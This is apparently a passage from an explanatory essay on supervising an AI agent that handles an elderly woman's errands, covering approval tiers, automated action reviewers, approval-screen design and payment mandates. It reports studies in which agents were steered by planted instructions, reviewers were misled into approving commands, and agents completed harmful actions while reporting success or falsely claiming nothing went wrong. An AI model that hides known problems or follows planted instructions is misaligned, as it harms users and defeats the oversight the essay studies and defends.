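| 12 within limits set in advance | Four grocery orders, three regular bills, two unchanged refills, three taxi rides | Sometimes | Small while the limits hold | Ruth and Ana, when they set the limits |
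| 3 for Ana | $1,200 to a new plumber, a $900 nonrefundable trip, a letter telling an insurer that Ruth can't manage stairs | Rarely | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Ana, after asking Ruth |
| 2 for a professional | Naproxen, an $18,000 IRA withdrawal | Rarely | A serious bleed, an avoidable tax bill | A pharmacist, a tax preparer |
| 1 forbidden | Replacing the contractor's bank details with details from an email | Not after the agent has paid | $18,000 | Nobody, because the agent may not do it |

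Asking Ana about the 22 harmless actions would be a waste. If a mistake in one of them cost Ruth $20, each request would lose about 60 cents under the original assumptions, and all 22 would lose about $13 a week. Not sending Ana the 12 routine actions also keeps Ruth's taxi rides private.

Ana can do something useful about each of her three requests. She can call the plumber, ask Ruth whether she still wants to visit her sister, and confirm that the letter about the stairs is true. At four minutes each, the requests would take her 12 minutes a week. The trip would be Ruth's own business if she hadn't asked Ana to check expensive, nonrefundable purchases.

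Even if Ruth or Ana says yes, the agent should wait for the pharmacist's reply before releasing the naproxen, and for the tax preparer's reply before releasing the money from the withdrawal.

Ruth's agent should not send the forbidden action to Ana for approval, even though a phone call could make it safe, because she could easily tap yes to the new bank details without making the call. If the contractor really has changed banks, Ana can phone him and enter the details herself. Anthropic has a similar rule for actions such as sending secrets outside a company. Its check is designed never to approve them, so a user who really wants one has to switch the check off or run the command personally. IMDA recommends enforcing rules for higher-risk actions in the surrounding software, because an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Ruth's agent should therefore have no means of editing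 a payee's account number.

Some actions will change groups. An apixaban refill is routine until Ruth falls, and then it needs a pharmacist. Family members will also disagree about which group an action belongs in. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. The reviewers were simulated, but Ruth and Ana could easily differ as much over which purchases are risky.

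Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harm done by several actions that are harmless individually. For example, the agent might download Ruth's bank statement, attach it to a draft, and send the draft to the clinic as a routine reply. The system would have to check the whole sequence to detect that the agent was giving away her financial records.

Ana and Ruth should decide deliberately which requests the system stops sending to Ana, rather than let it learn this from her approvals. Turan suggests adjusting a guard using the record of what a reviewer always approves or always blocks. Under that approach, the system might stop asking Ana about payments to tradespeople once she had approved 50 in a row. But the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes approved out of habit or haste, and Ana's 50 approvals might likewise mean only that she was busy.

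### A relative, a professional, an automated check or nobody

An automated check could review the same actions before Ana sees them. These checks are spreading quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its check would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, not only in its coding product.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a second AI agent rules on any action that would reach outside a coding agent's protected workspace. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, the second agent reviewed 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked a person. Under manual approval, people would have had to approve or refuse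 all 720.

A separate reviewer makes sense because the main agent's job is to finish the task, so it may treat a restriction as an obstacle. In tests with artificial examples, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and testers misled it into approving commands.

Catching more harmful actions usually means blocking more sound ones. The fast first stage of Anthropic's check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. A slower second look at the flagged actions reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a check that often blocks sound work is very annoying to use.

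Suppose a check with those final error rates reviewed Ruth's errands at almost no cost. Under the earlier assumptions, it would pay for itself whenever a mistake could cost more than about $5, compared with $463 for Ana, so it could review nearly everything. It also wouldn't become less reliable during long sessions, since Anthropic's check blocked dangerous commands at about the same rate however long the session was. All these figures come from coding work, though, and a check that recognizes dangerous commands may miss mistakes that involve Ruth's kidneys or her tax bracket.

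An automated refusal usually does little harm because the agent can try something else, but the alternative sometimes carries the same risk. If the check blocks naproxen for a patient taking apixaban, the agent might order ibuprofen, which also raises the risk of bleeding. The refusal has to rule out every painkiller in that class, or the agent should stop and ask the pharmacist.

Professionals know far more about whether an action is sound, but their cost varies widely. A five-minute call to a pharmacist takes about $1.67 of Ana's time. If the pharmacist caught 90% of harmful orders and never objected wrongly, and the chance of harm were 1%, the call would be worth making when the possible loss exceeded about $185. At the same 1% chance, an equally accurate tax preparer who charged $150 would be worth consulting only when the possible loss exceeded about $16,700. If the chance of a costly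 mistake were 10%, which is plausible for a large unplanned withdrawal, that threshold would fall to about $1,670. The accuracy figures are also assumptions, but the comparison shows why a family might call the pharmacist about every new medicine and see the tax preparer once a year.

| Reviewer | Main strength | Main weakness | Best use for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Knows Ruth's wishes and habits | May miss technical faults | Large or unusual actions that depend on what Ruth wants |
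| Professional | Can judge whether an action is sound | Costs more, and may not know what Ruth wants | Medicines, tax, contracts and settlements |
| Automated check | Reviews every action cheaply without tiring | Can misjudge whether Ruth agreed | A first check on everything that could do harm |
| Nobody | Causes no delay | Catches nothing | Harmless actions that Ruth can easily undo |

A family can combine these reviewers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both the agents and a person approve actions with high stakes.

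However, asking Ana about actions that an automated check has already allowed may achieve little. Anthropic's testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check let through. If Ana did no better, asking her would be worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeded about $11,000. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six refusals.

Ana could do much better than the testers at catching actions that Ruth never agreed to, the kind Anthropic's check tends to miss. If she caught 60% of the remaining harmful actions and wrongly refused 6% of the sound ones, the threshold would fall from $11,000 to about $1,400.

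## What the approval request should show

Most of Ruth's 40 weekly actions are handled elsewhere, but about three a week still reach Ana. How well she judges them depends partly on what the request on her phone shows. Nobody seems to have tested different request designs on relatives, so the evidence comes from volunteers, online participants and people who use agents at work.

The most basic failure is a request that names a step without showing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of the reports, part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command instead of its effect. In one prompt, the agent asked to run a program called setup.py, which looks routine, but approval would have allowed whatever code was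 inside. Another prompt showed a dense script that only changed one word in one file. Almost anyone could have judged that change if the prompt had shown it.

In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. Public complaints aren't a representative sample of what agents do, but the harm was often serious, and 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable.

"Pay Hartley Plumbing $1,200?" is much easier to read than a script, but it also shows Ana only what the agent will do next, not what will happen as a result.

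### How a harmless last step can break a rule

Sometimes nothing in the final action looks wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can tell that sending it would break the user's rule.

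This can happen without an attacker. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which individually harmless screens were harmful in combination. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for a woman named Mei. The booking page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, but according to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Ruth's naproxen is the same kind of problem, because apixaban is on the pharmacy's list and naproxen is on a store's website.

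Agents built on DeepSeek, Qwen and similar models completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Those built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did so in at most 3.6%, although three of the five versions tested also left much of the harmless work undone. More worrying for Ana, the agents had often recorded the danger. In more than 80% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its written reasoning, but confirmed the booking anyway and reported success without mentioning the problem. If the agent's report leaves out a problem, Ana can't assume the agent never found it.

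When the user stated the danger in one sentence of the instruction, the general-purpose models completed the harmful action in only 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. Ruth and Ana should therefore tell the agent directly that Ruth takes apixaban and can't have a new painkiller until a pharmacist agrees, even if her medication list is already in a file the agent can open.

### Four designs for the same request

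Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better request would help people catch these problems. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions involving email, documents or purchasing, for 960 decisions in all. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

The plain prompt briefly described the action. The second design added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but put the restriction first and, just above the buttons, combined the relevant steps into a statement of the consequence. In the auditor example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and left the volunteer to decide whether that broke the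 restriction.

| Design | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The advantage of the stated consequence over the log is much less certain. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the stated consequence and 39 of 120 with the log, and with 20 people per design, a few unusually careful volunteers could account for the difference. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of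 3.8, so the statement may help a lot or not at all. People also decided about five seconds faster with the statement, which is a reason to prefer it anyway. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either design.

Half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which probably made them more vigilant than Ana would be. Her long run of sound requests would make her more likely to approve out of habit. Even with the plain prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a whole session, refused it 13.6% of the time, though they were doing different work.

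The split also makes refusals look more accurate. Suppose Ana answers 156 requests a year and one in 50 is harmful. If she performed like the volunteers who saw the stated consequence, she would stop two of the three harmful requests and refuse about 22 sound ones. About nine in ten of her refusals would be mistaken, compared with about one in six in the experiment.

Compared with the plain prompt, she would stop about one more harmful request a year, refuse nine more sound ones and spend an extra 44 minutes. If a wrongful refusal cost $10 and her time were worth $20 an hour, as in the earlier example, stopping that one harmful request would cost a little over $100. That is cheap protection against an $18,000 fraud, if the volunteers' catch rate did not fall when harmful requests were rare.

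Another limit matters more for Ana. Every harmful request in the experiment broke a rule the user had stated, so nobody had to notice a drug interaction or a tax mistake. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a better layout helps lay people judge if an action is medically or financially sound.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Including the agent's explanation may not help the family member catch mistakes, because explanations often make people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions along with an AI system's answers. People agreed with wrong answers 78.2% of the time when the answer came alone, 82.8% when it came with an explanation, and 68.2% when it came with links to sources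 but no explanation.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil was said to have more than two thirds of South America's people, but the figures that followed made it about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, and with 83.3% when it was consistent. An approval request could therefore put figures that should match next to each other.

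*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives a good account of when explanations help. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. They accepted wrong advice less often with an explanation when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. They also accepted it less often when a correct answer earned them more money. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, so many won't check if following the explanation takes as much work as doing the task.

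Ana would need to know the tax rule to check a paragraph on how the agent calculated Ruth's required IRA withdrawal. If the request instead showed the agent's figure beside the account firm's January letter, she could spot a mismatch in seconds.

Better-organized evidence can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. After their aquarium test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 technology workers review an agent's answers using three kinds of summary. The workers identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although each design had different tasks. People liked seeing the assumptions, and one valued the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find.

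The researchers then built a fuller version of the checklist and tested it against the original display on 12 new participants. Those who correctly identified an error took about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% against 73%. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one. The green check marks may partly explain this, because they followed the agent's own record and so appeared even beside requirements the agent had wrongly marked as complete.

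People who supervise an agent working on screen also lack the evidence they need. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 13 of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one thought it had picked the cheapest product. The study warns that confirmations without evidence become "blind approvals" and recommends showing what the agent inspected and which options it considered. One participant wanted to see the top three choices and pick one.

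More evidence helps an approver only if it is relevant to the mistake the agent may have made. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who missed hidden defects had often run tests and inspected the results, but never ran the test that would have exposed the problem. An approver can make the same error, for example by carefully confirming the price on a forged invoice without checking whether the invoice is real. The request should therefore suggest a check that could reveal the likely mistake.

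### Rewriting one of Ana's requests

Suppose Ruth's water heater breaks and she tells the agent, "Get a new one, but don't pay the man until I have hot water." The agent finds a plumber, who invoices for full payment in advance. A poor request would be "Pay Hartley Plumbing $1,200 for water heater?" above a large green button marked "Approve". Ana knows that her mother needs a heater and that $1,200 is a believable price, so she would probably approve it.

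The table shows a better version.

| Part of the request | What Ana sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's instruction | "Get a new one, but don't pay the man until I have hot water." | Ruth's message, word for word |
| Exact action | Send $1,200 today from Ruth's checking account to Hartley Plumbing, account ending 4417 | The bank's payment form |
| Consequence | The plumber would have the full price before his visit on Thursday | The payment date and Ruth's calendar |
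| What can't be undone | Ruth may not get the money back after the bank sends it | The bank's terms |
| What is unknown | Whether the heater is in, and whether this account belongs to the plumber | Gaps in the agent's records |
| How to check | Call Ruth and ask her to run the hot tap. Call the plumber at the number on the state license register, not the one on the invoice | Ruth's contacts and the register |
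| Answers | Approve, refuse, or "not sure" | Three buttons of the same size |

Ana can see that the payment would break Ruth's rule without knowing anything about plumbing. If she is still tempted to pay, she can take a minute to call Ruth, who can answer reliably despite her memory loss because she only has to turn on a tap. Calling the plumber would also catch a forged account number.

The first line should quote Ruth's instruction in full, because Ana may never have heard it. If the agent shortened it to "replace water heater", Ana would not see the restriction that the payment violates. The monitoring software that supplies the facts for Hossain and colleagues' design also depended on the user's rules. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 30 when the researchers removed its comparison with those rules.

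The same layout would make the naproxen request much safer. The consequence line could warn that naproxen interacts with apixaban, and the suggested check would be to call Ruth's pharmacist. Ana could then make a good decision even if she hadn't known about the interaction. But if the software has missed it, the consequence line might read "Ruth will have tablets for her knee by tomorrow", and the layout would make the order look more thoroughly checked than it was. The unknown line should therefore always state whether a pharmacist has reviewed a new medicine.

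A request with this much detail takes longer to read than a one-line prompt, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers found the two more detailed designs considerably more demanding than the plain one. That makes it a bad format for routine grocery purchases, but the extra reading seems reasonable for three unusual requests a week.

### Delays, buttons and "not sure"

Making Ana wait before she can press a button would probably make her more cautious without making her a better judge. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures that forced people to think, such as a wait before they saw the AI's explanation, reduced acceptance of both wrong and right advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the same account of this line of research, saying that people relied on AI less but did not get better at telling when they should.

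A delay is more useful if Ana can learn something during it. During a ten-second countdown she can only reread the invoice, but if the agent holds the payment until Thursday evening, she can find out whether Ruth has hot water.

Some actions can go ahead provisionally. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents found and reversed the damage themselves in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Ruth's agent could likewise leave a letter in the outbox for an hour or reserve a hotel room with free cancellation. It can't take back a medical record that someone has already read, so Ana has to answer before the agent sends one.

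Default choices deserve suspicion because people tend to leave them unchanged. In one task in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a website had pre-ticked a box to share the user's information. Only a third of the people working alone unticked it or otherwise avoided the trap, compared with 80% of those supervising an agent. Each group had only about 11 people, and the agent may explain some of the difference, since it had stopped to ask about that box in an earlier test.

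Ana's request should therefore have no answer selected in advance, and refusing should take no more taps than approving. It should also have no "don't ask again" button. One of the coding prompts in Zhong and colleagues' paper offered this option beside an ordinary yes, so a user in a hurry could turn one approval into a standing permission. Ana and Ruth should decide whether to allow standing permissions separately, when nobody is waiting for a payment.

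The third button is for requests that Ana can't judge. When the agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study paused for approval, some participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting its proposal. In the test of three summaries, people could also answer that they had insufficient information instead of having to guess yes or no, and the researchers came to accept this as a correct answer for several tasks.

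For Ana, "not sure" should hold the action and send the same details to someone who can answer, such as a pharmacist for the naproxen or a tax preparer for the IRA. The screen should show the professional's fee and the last safe time to decide, because delaying an apixaban refill can also do harm. Ana may press "not sure" whenever she is tired. That is safer than pressing "approve", but if it happens often, she is getting too many requests or the wrong ones.

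### When the agent writes the summary

The strongest objection is that the family member must also trust the summary, which can repeat the agent's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

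Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how much a summary can mislead. They asked 162 American adults to check claims that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the claims were wrong. One group could read the full article, a second saw three relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from another AI. People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the claims, compared with 71.5% for those with the article and 64.7% for those with the paragraphs.

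Irons and colleagues' averages can be turned into approximate catch rates, because a person's accuracy and acceptance differ only in how they treat the wrong facts:

catch rate = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.30) ÷ 0.60

The group with the AI explanation was 80.8% accurate, so its catch rate was about (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.30) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 41%. The same calculation gives about 74% for the full article and 81% for the paragraphs. But people who used the paragraphs also rejected about 16% of the correct facts, compared with 2% for those who used the explanation.

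The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each fact, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. A badge reading "checked by a second AI" could therefore make Ana less careful even if the second AI had only been asked to defend the first one's work.

Hossain and colleagues accept the objection and call a consequence summary "a new point of trust", so they don't let the agent write it. Separate software records what the agent does, tracks where each file came from, and never uses the agent's account. Each statement links to the events behind it, and the summary marks any missing evidence. In a test on 120 harmful requests, the software recognized 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked evidence on six. It did much worse when parts of the record were missing, as they might be if Ruth's agent used a pharmacy website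 that the software couldn't monitor. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when such a summary is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues call that a necessary next study.

Links to evidence may not protect Ana either, because 189 of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source. The request itself should show the important evidence: Ruth's sentence, the bank's payee details and the relevant lines of the invoice. A family can't build monitoring software, but it can choose an agent that shows these originals, and it can treat anything the agent adds as an unverified claim.

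## Setting limits in advance so that fewer actions need approval

Twelve of Ruth's 40 weekly actions go ahead without an approval request because Ruth and Ana have already approved them as a group. If Ana misreads a request, one action goes wrong, but if she and Ruth write a permission badly, the agent can repeat the mistake every week until somebody notices.

A pre-authorization is better when software or a person can check its terms. "You can pay my bills" is a poor one because it leaves open which bills, how much and for how long.

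| Part | For Ruth's gas bill | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | Pay a bill | The agent also signs a new two-year gas contract |
| Counterparty (who gets the money) | The gas company, at the account number on its paper bill | A forged bill sends the money elsewhere |
| Amount per action | Up to $250 | One wrong bill takes thousands |
| Amount per period | Counts toward $900 a month | Small payments add up |
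| Purpose | Gas for Ruth's own house | The agent pays her son Paul's gas bill too |
| Expiry | 90 days | The permission outlasts Ruth's wish for it |
| Revocation | Ruth or Ana can stop it at any time | They have to wait for it to expire |
| Record | The bill, the payment and the rule that allowed it | Nobody can check the payments afterward |

The purpose of a purchase is the hardest thing for software to check. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within a company card's spending limit and still exceed its authority. If Ruth allows $100 for groceries and the agent spends it on a toaster at the supermarket, the shop and the amount are within her limits, but the purchase isn't what she approved.

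### The order of "never", "ask" and "always"

Most permission systems have rules for what the agent may never do, what it must ask about and what it may always do. Two rules can cover the same action, so the software needs an order for checking them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks "never" rules first, then "ask", then "always", and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific.

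Suppose Ruth's rules are "ask about any payment over $250" and "always pay the gas company", and the January gas bill is $262. Under Claude Code's order, the agent asks. Docker's *Permissions* describes another agent product that checks "never", then "always", then "ask", so it would pay the bill without asking. Ruth and Ana can avoid the conflict by changing the second rule to "always pay the gas company up to $250". The bill then doesn't match the "always" rule, and both products would ask if they ask about anything unlisted.

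"Never" rules come first in both products, and in Claude Code an "always" rule can't create an exception to one. If Ruth wrote "never send bank transfers" because she was worried about scams, the agent couldn't pay the gas company by transfer either. A "never" rule therefore has to cover exactly what the family wants to forbid.

The family also has to decide what the agent should do when no rule covers an action. Asking Ana is the sensible default when she is available. Claude Code has a setting that refuses any action it would otherwise ask about, which Anthropic recommends for automated work when nobody is there to answer. That setting would suit Ana's two weeks off in the summer.

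### Why the limits should sit outside the agent

Anthropic states that these rules are enforced by Claude Code, the program around the AI model, rather than by the model itself. This makes the rules firmer than an instruction in a prompt.

A limit stated only in conversation can also be lost. Claude Code's automated check treats "don't do that until I've looked" as a reason to block an action, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the program shortens long conversations to save space. Anthropic warns that shortening can remove the instruction and recommends a written "never" rule for a guarantee. If Ruth tells her agent in September to stop using a certain pharmacy, someone should also take that pharmacy off the list.

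Written rules have gaps because software blocks only what matches the rule. A Claude Code rule against "git push", a command that uploads code, doesn't block the same command with an extra option in the middle. A rule against paying "Hartley Plumbing" might not block a payment to "Hartley Plumbing LLC". It is safer to have the bank block transfers by account number, since the bank sees every transfer however the agent words it. The firmest limit is to withhold access entirely. Ruth's agent can't withdraw money from her IRA if nobody has given it the login.

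### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started, is a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. It turns a pre-authorization into a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user allows. If the user is present, she sees the final basket and approves it. If she isn't, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a longer process:

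1. The agent drafts the limits, such as which shops it may use and how much it may spend.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software and not by an AI model, shows the limits to the user. Her approval produces a signed "open" mandate that only this agent can use.
3. The agent finds something to buy, and the shop signs a statement of the basket and the price.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that one basket and presents it together with the open one.
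5. The shop checks the basket against the limits, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment. Both must use ordinary code for this.
6. Each sends back a signed receipt. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user approved.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* also requires a checker to treat any limit it doesn't recognize as violated. AP2 has no limit for medicine doses, though developers may define new ones. If Ruth's mandate included "no dose changes", this cautious rule would require a pharmacy whose software didn't recognize that limit to reject even a correct refill.

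The money limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* are close to what Ruth needs: permitted payees, a price range, dates, how often the agent may pay, and a total budget. The budget test is simple:

amount requested + total already spent ≤ budget

But this budget is a total for the whole mandate, not a monthly limit. A single 90-day mandate for $2,700 would let the agent spend everything in the first week. To limit spending to $900 a month, Ruth would need three $900 mandates, each dated for a different month.

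The same document defines the price limit in cents, but one of its examples appears to be in dollars. Ruth's $250 limit is 25,000 cents, and software that read the 25,000 as dollars would allow $25,000. Ana should therefore look for the limit in plain words on the final screen, after the software has interpreted it.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. In one of its samples, permission to spend up to $200 at one shop lasts an hour. That is too short for Ruth's recurring bills, but with a 90-day permission she needs a way to cancel early. Version 0.2 of AP2 describes how mandates expire but not how to withdraw one.

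AP2 is still developing in late 2026, and its standards work is continuing at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Shops also don't all have to support signed mandates. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related set of rules for online shopping, a shop must refuse a purchase without a signed mandate only if both the shop and the agent's platform support the feature.

### Cards for agents, and who keeps the running total

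The card networks are building something similar. Visa can issue a token for a single agent and use a passkey to confirm the user's instruction. It also promises controls in its network, outside the agent. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a cardholder authorized. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) said Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into its agent service, Agent Pay, in the following months.

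Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Agents were still making few purchases, Hobart-Williams reported the same week in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize a payment.

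Monthly limits are hard to enforce when an agent buys from several shops. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit the limit and the fourth takes the total over it, but the fourth shop sees only a valid card. To enforce the limit, someone has to add up the purchases across all the shops.

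EMVCo (2026), the technical body for card payments, published a draft framework for this on September 1. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared record that shops, banks and networks could consult before, during and after a purchase. Comments closed on September 30, and the framework was still in development in October. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that an agent needs a verified identity, a defined scope and authority that a person can withdraw. He wrote that work on shared standards for these still had to be done.

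Without waiting for them, Ruth can open a separate account for the agent and top it up to $900 on the first of each month. Adding a full $900 every month instead would let unspent money build up. If she also turns off overdrafts, the bank will enforce the total even when the agent or a shop makes a mistake. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* includes budget caps among the outer barriers that limit damage when approval rules fail.

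### UPI Circle

India already has a delegation system designed for families. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the instant payment system UPI, launched UPI Circle in August 2024. An account holder, the "primary user", can let up to five "secondary users" pay from her account.

Under partial delegation, the secondary user starts a payment and the primary user approves it with her PIN. Under full delegation, the secondary user can complete payments alone. The launch rules capped these payments at ₹5,000 each and ₹15,000 a month (about $160), and included a 24-hour cooling-off period after linking. BHIM, the payments corporation's own app, added full delegation in November 2025, with permissions lasting from one month to five years.

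Partial delegation requires approval for each payment, while full delegation authorizes payments in advance. A family can start with the first and move to the second once they trust the arrangement. But only the account owner can approve payments. If Ruth owned the account and Ana were the secondary user, Ruth would be approving Ana's payments. For Ana to approve Ruth's, Ruth would have to spend from Ana's account. That suits a student living on a parent's money but works badly for a mother with her own savings. The Reserve Bank of India's trusted-person proposal would let a relative approve payments from Ruth's own account, as she needs, but the November draft leaves out UPI.

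### Delegating more than payments

A payment mandate can't authorize the agent to read Ruth's test results. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general method that extends OAuth, the system that lets an app use part of someone's account without learning the password. A website would receive one token identifying the user, a second identifying the agent, and a third recording what the user has allowed that agent to do. The paper also suggests translating permissions from everyday language into structured rules that people can inspect.

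With a system like this, Ruth's pharmacy could tell her agent apart from Ruth and let it request refills but not change her address. If Ruth gives the agent her password instead, the pharmacy can't tell them apart and has to allow both actions. The paper proposes a design and does not test whether families write good permissions. In late 2026, Ruth would have to depend on whatever separate access each pharmacy or clinic offers.

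### Powers that need their own signature

A power of attorney is a form of pre-authorization, and the American Uniform Power of Attorney Act places a useful limit on broad ones. Even a document that grants general authority over someone's property leaves out certain powers unless it grants them expressly. They include making gifts, changing who inherits an account or insurance policy, creating or changing a trust, and delegating the authority to someone else. The Act's standard form includes a warning that these powers could greatly reduce a person's property or change who gets it after death, and the person has to initial each power separately to grant it.

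The Act also limits gifts. Unless the document says otherwise, an attorney with the power to make gifts can give each recipient no more than the annual federal gift-tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026. The Act applies, with variations, in the states that have adopted it.

The same rule would make sense in an agent's settings. If Ana turns on "manage Ruth's accounts", that should not let the agent replace the beneficiary of Ruth's IRA, even though a website may list this as an account setting. The company could require a separate permission from Ruth for each such power. Ana also can't give the agent authority she doesn't have, so it should not change a beneficiary at her request if Ruth's power of attorney didn't grant her that power.

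### Advance directives and standing orders

An advance directive records someone's wishes about medical care for a time when they can't express them. Every American state recognizes some form of it. In England and Wales, an adult can make a legally binding advance decision to refuse a treatment but not to demand one, which is like an agent setting that can forbid an action but can't require it.

Under English law, an advance decision doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person didn't anticipate the current circumstances and would have decided differently if they had. The person can also withdraw it without putting anything in writing, as long as they still have capacity. Ruth's agent likewise needs to stop when the facts have changed, and to let her cancel her advance instructions just by saying "stop".

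In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argue that living wills, the directives that give treatment instructions, have failed. Many people never write one. Those who do often can't predict what they will want, can't express it clearly, or write a document that never reaches the doctor making the decision. Prediction is less of a problem for Ruth's routine payments, because it is far easier to know in advance what she will want done about a gas bill than about a ventilator. But her permission to refill a prescription depends on medical facts that may change.

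Hospitals and pharmacies use standing orders for routine care. A doctor specifies who may and may not receive a flu vaccine, for example, and a nurse or pharmacist can then give it without a new order each time. This works because a trained person checks every patient against the criteria. Giving an agent permission to refill prescriptions is similar to writing a standing order, but it can easily leave out this check.

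### Ruth's limits

Ruth and Ana sit down together on December 7 and look through a year of statements. The 12 routine actions are four grocery orders, three regular bills, two refills and three taxi rides. Groceries average $80 a week and taxis $42. The gas, electricity and phone bills come to $245 a month, and the refills cost $20. With 4.33 weeks in an average month:

4.33 × ($80 + $42) + $245 + $20 ≈ $793

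They choose $900, which leaves about $107 for a cold month or an extra taxi. Their written permission covers the following:

- **Payees:** two supermarkets, the gas, electricity and phone companies, one pharmacy and one taxi firm. Ana copies the account numbers from paper bills.
- **Amounts:** up to $250 for any bill, order or ride, and up to $900 a month, which they count over any 30 days.
- **Purpose:** Ruth's own food, household bills, medicines and local travel.
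- **New payees:** only Ruth or Ana can add one, and the agent must wait 24 hours before the first payment.
- **Medicines:** refills of the same drug at the same strength and dose. The agent may not change a dose, add a medicine or accept a substitute.
- **Expiry:** March 7, which is 90 days away.
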